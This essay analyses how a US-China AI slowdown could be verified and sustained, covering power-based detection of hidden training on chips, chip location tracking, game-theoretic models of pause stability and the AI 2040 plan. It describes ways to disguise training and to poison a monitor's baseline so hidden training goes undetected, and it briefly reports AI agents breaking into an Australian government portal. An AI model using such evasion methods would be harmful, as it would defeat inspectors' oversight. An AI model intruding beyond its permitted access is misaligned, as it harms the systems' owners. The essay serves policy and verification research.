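Two experiments in 2026 tested whether an inspector could tell what a chip was doing by measuring its electricity supply. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took five-second recordings while it trained and ran 17 language models and did 25 other kinds of computing. Their software distinguished training, running a model and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, including for models not used to develop it. Training is recognizable mainly because the power dips briefly each time the chip updates the model.

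The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28 and 69 percent. Tested on each disguise after learning from the others, the software caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth mixed small updates to part of a model into its ordinary use, and the software caught it only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power use raised this to at least 98 percent.

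Someone evading a limit would try disguises that nobody had thought of. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore used software that learned what the declared work looked like and flagged anything else. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

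The monitoring software's weak point is the recording of declared work that it learns from. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the half hour of recordings that set the alarm level could keep the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training. Inspectors might then take the lack of an alarm as evidence that no hidden training had occurred. To guard against this, they would need to witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with disguised training of their own.

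An alarm shows only that the chip did something its operator had not declared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. The number of false alarms could be a problem in a large data center. If 10,000 chips each raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 1,100 an hour. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on one alarm. Inspectors could also look for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run needs many chips. But both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

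### What exists outside the laboratory

The tools closest to wide use show where a chip is. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a security mechanism for exported AI chips, which could be site inspections, statements from companies or location signals from the chips. An inspector can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. Light in an optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the signal travels there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometers away.

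In March, the American semiconductor industry's association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not comment. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that a Washington research center also found location signals to be the cheapest option, and that the bill would let officials locate a smuggled chip but not disable it.

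Nvidia has since taken some steps on its own. On November 30, it said that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports which chips they have and where, and that it would check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted.

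According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose approval the Chip Security Act needed agreed on December 3 to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an earlier text of the act called only for "periodic" inspections. If a company knows when inspectors are coming, it can move its chips before they arrive. That text also gave officials up to a year to impose the requirement.

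Location tracking was designed to stop smuggling, but treaty inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Several methods for checking this exist, mostly on paper. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable in and out of a data center. It would make short digital fingerprints of all the traffic and send only those to the inspector, while the operator kept the data. Later, the inspector would pick fingerprints at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the declared work.

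Random checks can be efficient. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of including at least one, however much traffic there is. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device makes it hard to send the results of secret work out through the cables, but it cannot detect work whose results stay inside the building.

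*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares other methods, which would make the chip or the operator prove what it had computed. Secure areas inside a chip are fast, but both sides have to trust the manufacturer. Replaying saved stages of a training run takes little computing but gives only statistical assurance. Cryptographic proofs require no trust in the hardware but take a great deal of computing. Nvidia's H100 already has a secure area, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that using it to check a treaty still needs research. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that built-in controls strong enough to resist governments were two to five years away, and they proposed keeping inspectors at the sites until then.

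Joint inspections are the least developed part of verification. The experiments used equipment whose owners cooperated, and no inspector had to work in a rival country's data center. The draft treaty schedules joint trials by the United States and China for the third of its six stages, after the two governments have begun exchanging confidential information about their data centers.

### Detection in time

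There are strong reasons not to rely on any of this. Nobody can rule out hidden clusters, better methods let smaller clusters do the same work, and much of the research can be done on hardware that the draft does not monitor. The inspectors' tools have so far worked only on one chip at a time. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence could kill everyone and that a breakout must never succeed, so by their standard a system that catches most cheats is not good enough.

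Supporters of verification can answer that a treaty only has to catch a dangerous project before it succeeds. At the speed assumed above, the hidden cluster of 11,600 chips would need about 500 days to repeat Grok 4's training run, and longer to go well beyond it. A government would also have to obtain the chips, prepare a building and do experiments first.

The longer a secret project runs, the more likely other countries are to discover it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose they have a 10 percent chance of discovering it each month. They would then have a 29 percent chance of finding it during a 100-day training run, but a 92 percent chance if the project took two years from start to finish. If better methods made the project smaller and the monthly chance fell to 2 percent, their chance over two years would be only 38 percent.

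The reply is therefore strongest if a treaty starts early, while dangerous projects are still large and slow. Scher and colleagues also think their own draft would work if governments adopted it soon but might not after further advances. A research ban gains time by slowing improvements in efficiency, but it is the rule inspectors would find hardest to check.

Early detection does little against a country that breaks the limit openly. If it expelled the inspectors from a site as large as Colossus 2, everyone would know at once, but the country could repeat Grok 4's training run there in less than two weeks. Sanctions would take much longer to have any effect. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI, and instead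 rely on monitoring and the threat of force to deter an open breakout.

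## Whether rival governments would sign and keep an agreement

Inspectors can do little until governments sign a treaty, and governments will pay for inspections only while the treaty serves their interests. Two rivals might sign willingly and find a few years later that the treaty no longer served them, even though neither had cheated, because chips keep accumulating under it and each year a government that broke it could advance its AI faster.

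### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

A government that stops alone fears that its rival will catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long that would take in a model of a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion. As in the earlier model of a lead, diffusion contributes less as the gap narrows.

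Suppose the leader is 60 units ahead and the follower advances 10 units a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from copying. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice as long as its initial pace implies, because copying adds less as the gap narrows. After three months the gap is 35 units and copying adds fewer than 5 units a month. After six months the gap is still 19 units.

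Gan's fuller version, in which research speeds up as AI improves, also gives a 12-month catch-up time, with 81 percent of the follower's initial progress coming from diffusion. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements, and Gan calculated the amount of diffusion that would fit them.

On these numbers, the leader could pause alone for up to 12 months without losing first place. If it used the time for safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 80 to 29 percent. A joint pause of the same length would lower it only slightly further, to 27 percent, but a joint pause can last longer. The chance would fall to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36.

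Those low figures assume that the first country to develop AI that surpasses human scientists also ends the danger from the other country's AI, for example through defensive action. If the other country's project continues, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

Rules that bind only one country can raise the danger. In the model, a ceiling on monthly risk in the leading country lowers the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the chance of a catastrophe anywhere from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when its systems are most capable, and the follower catches up. A rule that researchers may use only models some months old has a similar effect, raising the chance of a catastrophe anywhere to 87 percent. Amodei's proposed waiting period is a rule of this kind, though a much shorter wait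 might do less harm.

### What a government would pay for monitoring

Gan then asks when both countries would accept a joint pause. Gan assumes that each government values survival at 1 and complete strategic control at 4, and that they split control equally unless one wins outright. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do.

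If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. The same arithmetic gives the other payoffs to a government:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma, and both advance. With monitoring, a government that catches its rival cheating in time can restart its own program. The cheating government then gets 1.0 from an open race instead of 3.2 from a successful breakout. If the chance of being caught in time is 32 percent, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the agreement.

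A 32 percent chance of catching a cheat is enough to deter cheating, because a government that cheats has a lot to lose. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would put a burden on each side more than three times as large as its gain from the agreement. Scher and colleagues think a breakout must never succeed, so they would find the 32 percent standard useless.

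The cost of monitoring can also rule out an agreement. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each government than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 to monitor it. A voluntary agreement is possible only if monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs less than 1.5. Even then the governments might race, because racing together is still an equilibrium.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

During a pause in Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. Four times as much computing power doubles the speed of research, so after a year a secret project could work twice as fast. The follower is no closer to the leader than when the pause began, but it could now close the gap faster.

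| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

With each month of the pause, inspectors have less time to catch a cheat, so governments must pay for more inspectors. The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. After that, neither government would choose to keep paying, even if both had complied throughout.

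That date moves a good deal when Gan changes one input at a time in a planned 36-month pause:

| Change | Last month at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
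| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore worth more. Gan assumes it cuts the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent.

From month 31.8 on, a cheat could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, because less than 4.2 months of the pause would remain. This suggests restarting earlier, a remedy Gan mentions. With the original costs, a pause planned for 25 months would never reach the dangerous stretch, because by month 18.9 only about six months would be left, too few for the follower to catch up. The game does not count what a cheat might gain by closing only part of the gap.

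Gan says no evidence guides the values chosen for survival and control. The monitoring cost is also invented, as is the assumption that the follower always has 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. If that time also shrinks, the agreement fails at month 12.4. The dates are therefore illustrations, but a cheat's speed grows whenever computing power grows during a pause, whatever numbers are chosen.

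Being overtaken also counts as a disaster in the game, though it may not be one. In the underlying model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to develop AI that surpasses human scientists. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

The result also depends heavily on how dangerous governments think a race would be. Putting other estimates into Gan's formulas, with everything else unchanged, gives:

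| Chance of catastrophe both governments expect from a race | Last month at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| 20% | Never holds |
| 30% | About 6 |
| 40% | 18.9 |
| 50% | About 28 |
| 60% | Never holds |

At a risk of 20 percent, governments would not give up much to avoid a race. At 60 percent, a government that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than carry out its threat to restart the race, so the rival could cheat without fear. Gan finds the same problem with the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario. There, the threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research has made a race more survivable, and the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

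### A plan for a verified slowdown

The most detailed plan for such an agreement is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its authors present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, called Plan A, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the six authors, who include Thomas Larsen and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, call for a "verified slowdown" by all major powers.

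Under the deal described in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, which few companies can make. They would trace existing chips and move them into licensed data centers that each side could audit. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post and parts of the scenario, expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare.

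In the early 2030s both countries would develop AI quickly under a shared ceiling on its capabilities, which they would raise together. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would still train the models and sell their services, and anyone in the world could use them. In the middle of the decade, development would pause when AI was about as capable as the most gifted people. These systems would then work in guarded data centers on how to make more powerful AI safe. AI from other companies and countries would monitor them.

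Alexander calls the agreement "trustless", meaning that each side should gain from it even if it expects the other to cheat whenever it can. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests a difficulty, because the audits that make trust unnecessary also expose each country to its rival. Gan's game leaves out this exposure and treats what governments spend on monitoring as its only cost.

The planned pause would last five years, but in Gan's main example the agreement fails in the second year. Alexander is less worried about cheating, because he expects the two countries to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. He cites an estimate that a project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

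These estimates can be reconciled. In Gan's model, the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would support. It catches up within a year mostly by copying a leader that has stopped, and it would take much longer to get far ahead. Whether a five-year pause is safe therefore depends partly on whether a small lead is enough to do harm.

Two features of Plan A could shorten the time to respond to cheating. Computing power keeps growing, which speeds up a cheater's research. Kokotajlo also wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can check their work, but this openness spreads methods too. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion gives a paused leader about three more months before the follower catches up, so faster diffusion would presumably let the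 follower catch up sooner.

In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a contributor to the project proposed a variant that he thought might gain 15 to 30 years by heavily restricting the supply of chips while letting methods improve. If computing power stopped growing, the time to respond in Gan's model would stop shrinking, though better methods would still make hidden projects easier.

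### Who stays ahead

Plan A assumes that China would accept because it shares many American fears and is behind. Alexander argues that an enforced tie would favor China. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the same terms would make the deal unacceptable in Washington, because China would gain access to American methods, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

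Gan's model strengthens this objection. When the leader would get 55 percent of strategic control instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement fails at month 10.8. At 60 percent it fails at month 2.9. But giving the countries equal computing power also makes the agreement fail sooner. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

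Cheaper monitoring is the only change that helps in both cases. If monitoring cost half as much as assumed, near equals could start an agreement that they otherwise could not. Washington and Beijing would therefore have a reason to develop inspection tools together before they agree on what to limit.

Rival governments would also have to settle how to share the wealth that AI creates. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese by 100 percent, America's would become nine times larger relative to China's in ten years, and America could crush China. Plan A would confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties could monitor. This would address the problem of relative gains, but governments would have to open their factories as well as their data centers to monitoring.

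### What Washington and Beijing want

Neither government has asked for such a treaty. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, Trump wrote about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and said China agreed. He had told American companies not to slow down, so that they would keep their lead over China, and had dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. In terms of Gan's game, he sees too little danger in a race to give up much to avoid one.

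By November he had accepted some need for care. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes his summary of the contest, "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his term for AI. He told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

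Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also argued against slowing down, saying that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that frontier American laboratories provide the best defense. This would be a reason to race even if superintelligence were far off, since the attackers are already using the models, but it does not show that defense requires unlimited speed.

Xi speaks more about losing control. He said in Washington that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that he repeated the point in Shenzhen and called for joint work to prevent security risks. But Chinese officials have dismissed American proposals for pacing as a way to keep China behind.

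They have reason to be suspicious. Washington tightened its limits on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Amodei's plan openly starts by lengthening the American lead. An offer to slow down together is harder for Beijing to trust when it comes with a policy meant to keep China from ever catching up.

### An alert channel

The September summit produced an agreement about AI. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one describes the same arrangements but calls the subject AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to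 use Trump's term, "super intelligence."

China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had led the first round just before the summit.

An alert channel is useful because a country may not know whether an attack is deliberate, and a quick message might prevent retaliation. When OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, Australia could treat the intrusion as an accident by a friendly country's company. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing could reassure the other if the same thing happened between them.

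Nobody outside the talks knows yet when a government should send that message. Stephen Wu, an investor, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident. Public statements also leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

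A channel of this kind does not limit either country's AI development. Neither has to give up a lead or admit inspectors, and each benefits from receiving a warning even if it plans to race, so two governments that reject a slowdown could agree to it in one summit. An agreement to limit development would require much more than a telephone line, because each government would have to know that the other was not working in secret.

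The channel could still help a later treaty. Gan's game assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, but real inspectors would, and the accused government would need a fast way to explain itself. Officials who had already handled real incidents together would be better prepared for that.

### What November added

Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected competition to continue alongside the talks. Exchanging test methods is a modest first step towards verification, because two governments cannot enforce a limit on capability unless they measure it the same way.

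Trump and Xi met on November 19. The next day, Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called this an important result and said it had "nothing to do with competition". VOA found no mention of the agreement in the written statements after the meeting.

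That understanding is also easier to reach than a limit on development, because neither government would give up any capability. A commander who uses AI to choose targets faster can comply by having a person approve each operation. Neither government has said how the other could check that it was complying.

The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No major outlet appears to have reported an outcome by early December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said before Shenzhen that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

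Military contacts have moved a little further. Defense officials from both countries discussed crisis communications in Washington on November 2 and 3, and officials met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. The two sides are slowly negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as saying that Washington wants "strategic stability" while insisting on a favorable balance of power in the region. Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

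Katzke and Futerman expect trust to grow as each side keeps small promises. If it does, common tests and alerts could lead to shared counts of chips, then joint inspections and finally a limit. The risk is that governments sign the easy agreements and stop there. The alert channel and the military understanding would not slow a race between two countries, even if both countries observed them perfectly.

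In October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, under which they would cut tariffs and ease export controls on rare earths and chipmaking tools. Miller (2026), in *المعركة التالية هي حرب الرقائق*, writes that both governments treated the truce as a calculated pause. China wanted time to reduce its dependence on foreign chips, and the United States wanted time to find other sources of rare earths. The Shenzhen summit ended without an extension of the truce, which is due to expire in January. An AI treaty would face the same pressure if each side spent the pause preparing for the treaty to end.

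### Ending a pause well or badly

A pause ends well if safety research has made it reasonable to resume development. In Plan A, governments restart development in 2040, after AI systems have helped work out how to make more powerful ones follow human intentions. Before restarting, they hand control of matters such as nuclear launches to AI they are certain they can trust. Alexander says the date suits the story. He would wait until 2100 if the research took that long, because he thinks trustworthy AI could keep the peace by then.

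Both governments would have to accept the same evidence that it was safe to resume. They might disagree even with identical data, because the government that expected to win a renewed race would have more reason to call the research finished. If AI helped with the research, it would be assessing its own successors, so people would need some way to check its conclusions.

Setting the date in advance avoids that argument and makes cheating pointless near the end, but development then resumes whether or not the research has succeeded. In Gan's main scenario, ending a joint pause after 36 months adds little risk, since extending it to 48 months lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 2.3 to 1.5 percent. But if development at full speed would take 36 months instead of 18 to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, a 36-month pause leaves a 10.3 percent chance. Governments would have to choose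 the date without knowing which case they were in.

Some people would prefer a much longer halt. The AI Futures Project describes a longer halt, Plan S, and its members say in the online discussion that it might be better than Plan A. They recommend Plan A mainly because they expect any treaty to break down eventually. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes their view that it is better for superintelligence to arrive sooner under good conditions than later in a chaotic race.

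An agreement could end badly through a breakout, and better methods make a breakout more likely. One participant in the discussion asked what would happen if researchers in monitored laboratories found a way to build superintelligence with very few chips. Both governments would know the method and could use it in secret. The treaty would then survive only if each refused to run the system even when it thought the other might. That takes far more fear of the technology than signing the treaty does.

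A third country could also upset a pause between the United States and China. Alexander thinks no other country can do much without American or Chinese consent, because the chip supply is concentrated. That holds for new chips, but many existing ones are outside both countries. Miller estimates that data centers abroad and smuggled chips may supply half or more of China's computing power. A treaty would therefore need cooperation from the countries that host those data centers, and Plan A offers them access to AI and a share of the wealth in return.

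A change of government is harder to guard against through a treaty's design. Alexander gives two examples. Russia suspended New START, its nuclear treaty with the United States, in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. These agreements broke down because the governments' wider relations changed or a new leader judged the bargain differently, not because inspectors could no longer count weapons.

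Plan A would run from an agreement in 2029 to a restart in 2040, through at least two American presidential elections. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, write that only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s in this scenario. Candidates in those elections would be asking voters to keep a treaty with China during the largest loss of jobs in the country's history. The plan would pay every citizen a dividend from the growth, and support for the treaty might come to depend more on that payment than on estimates of the danger.
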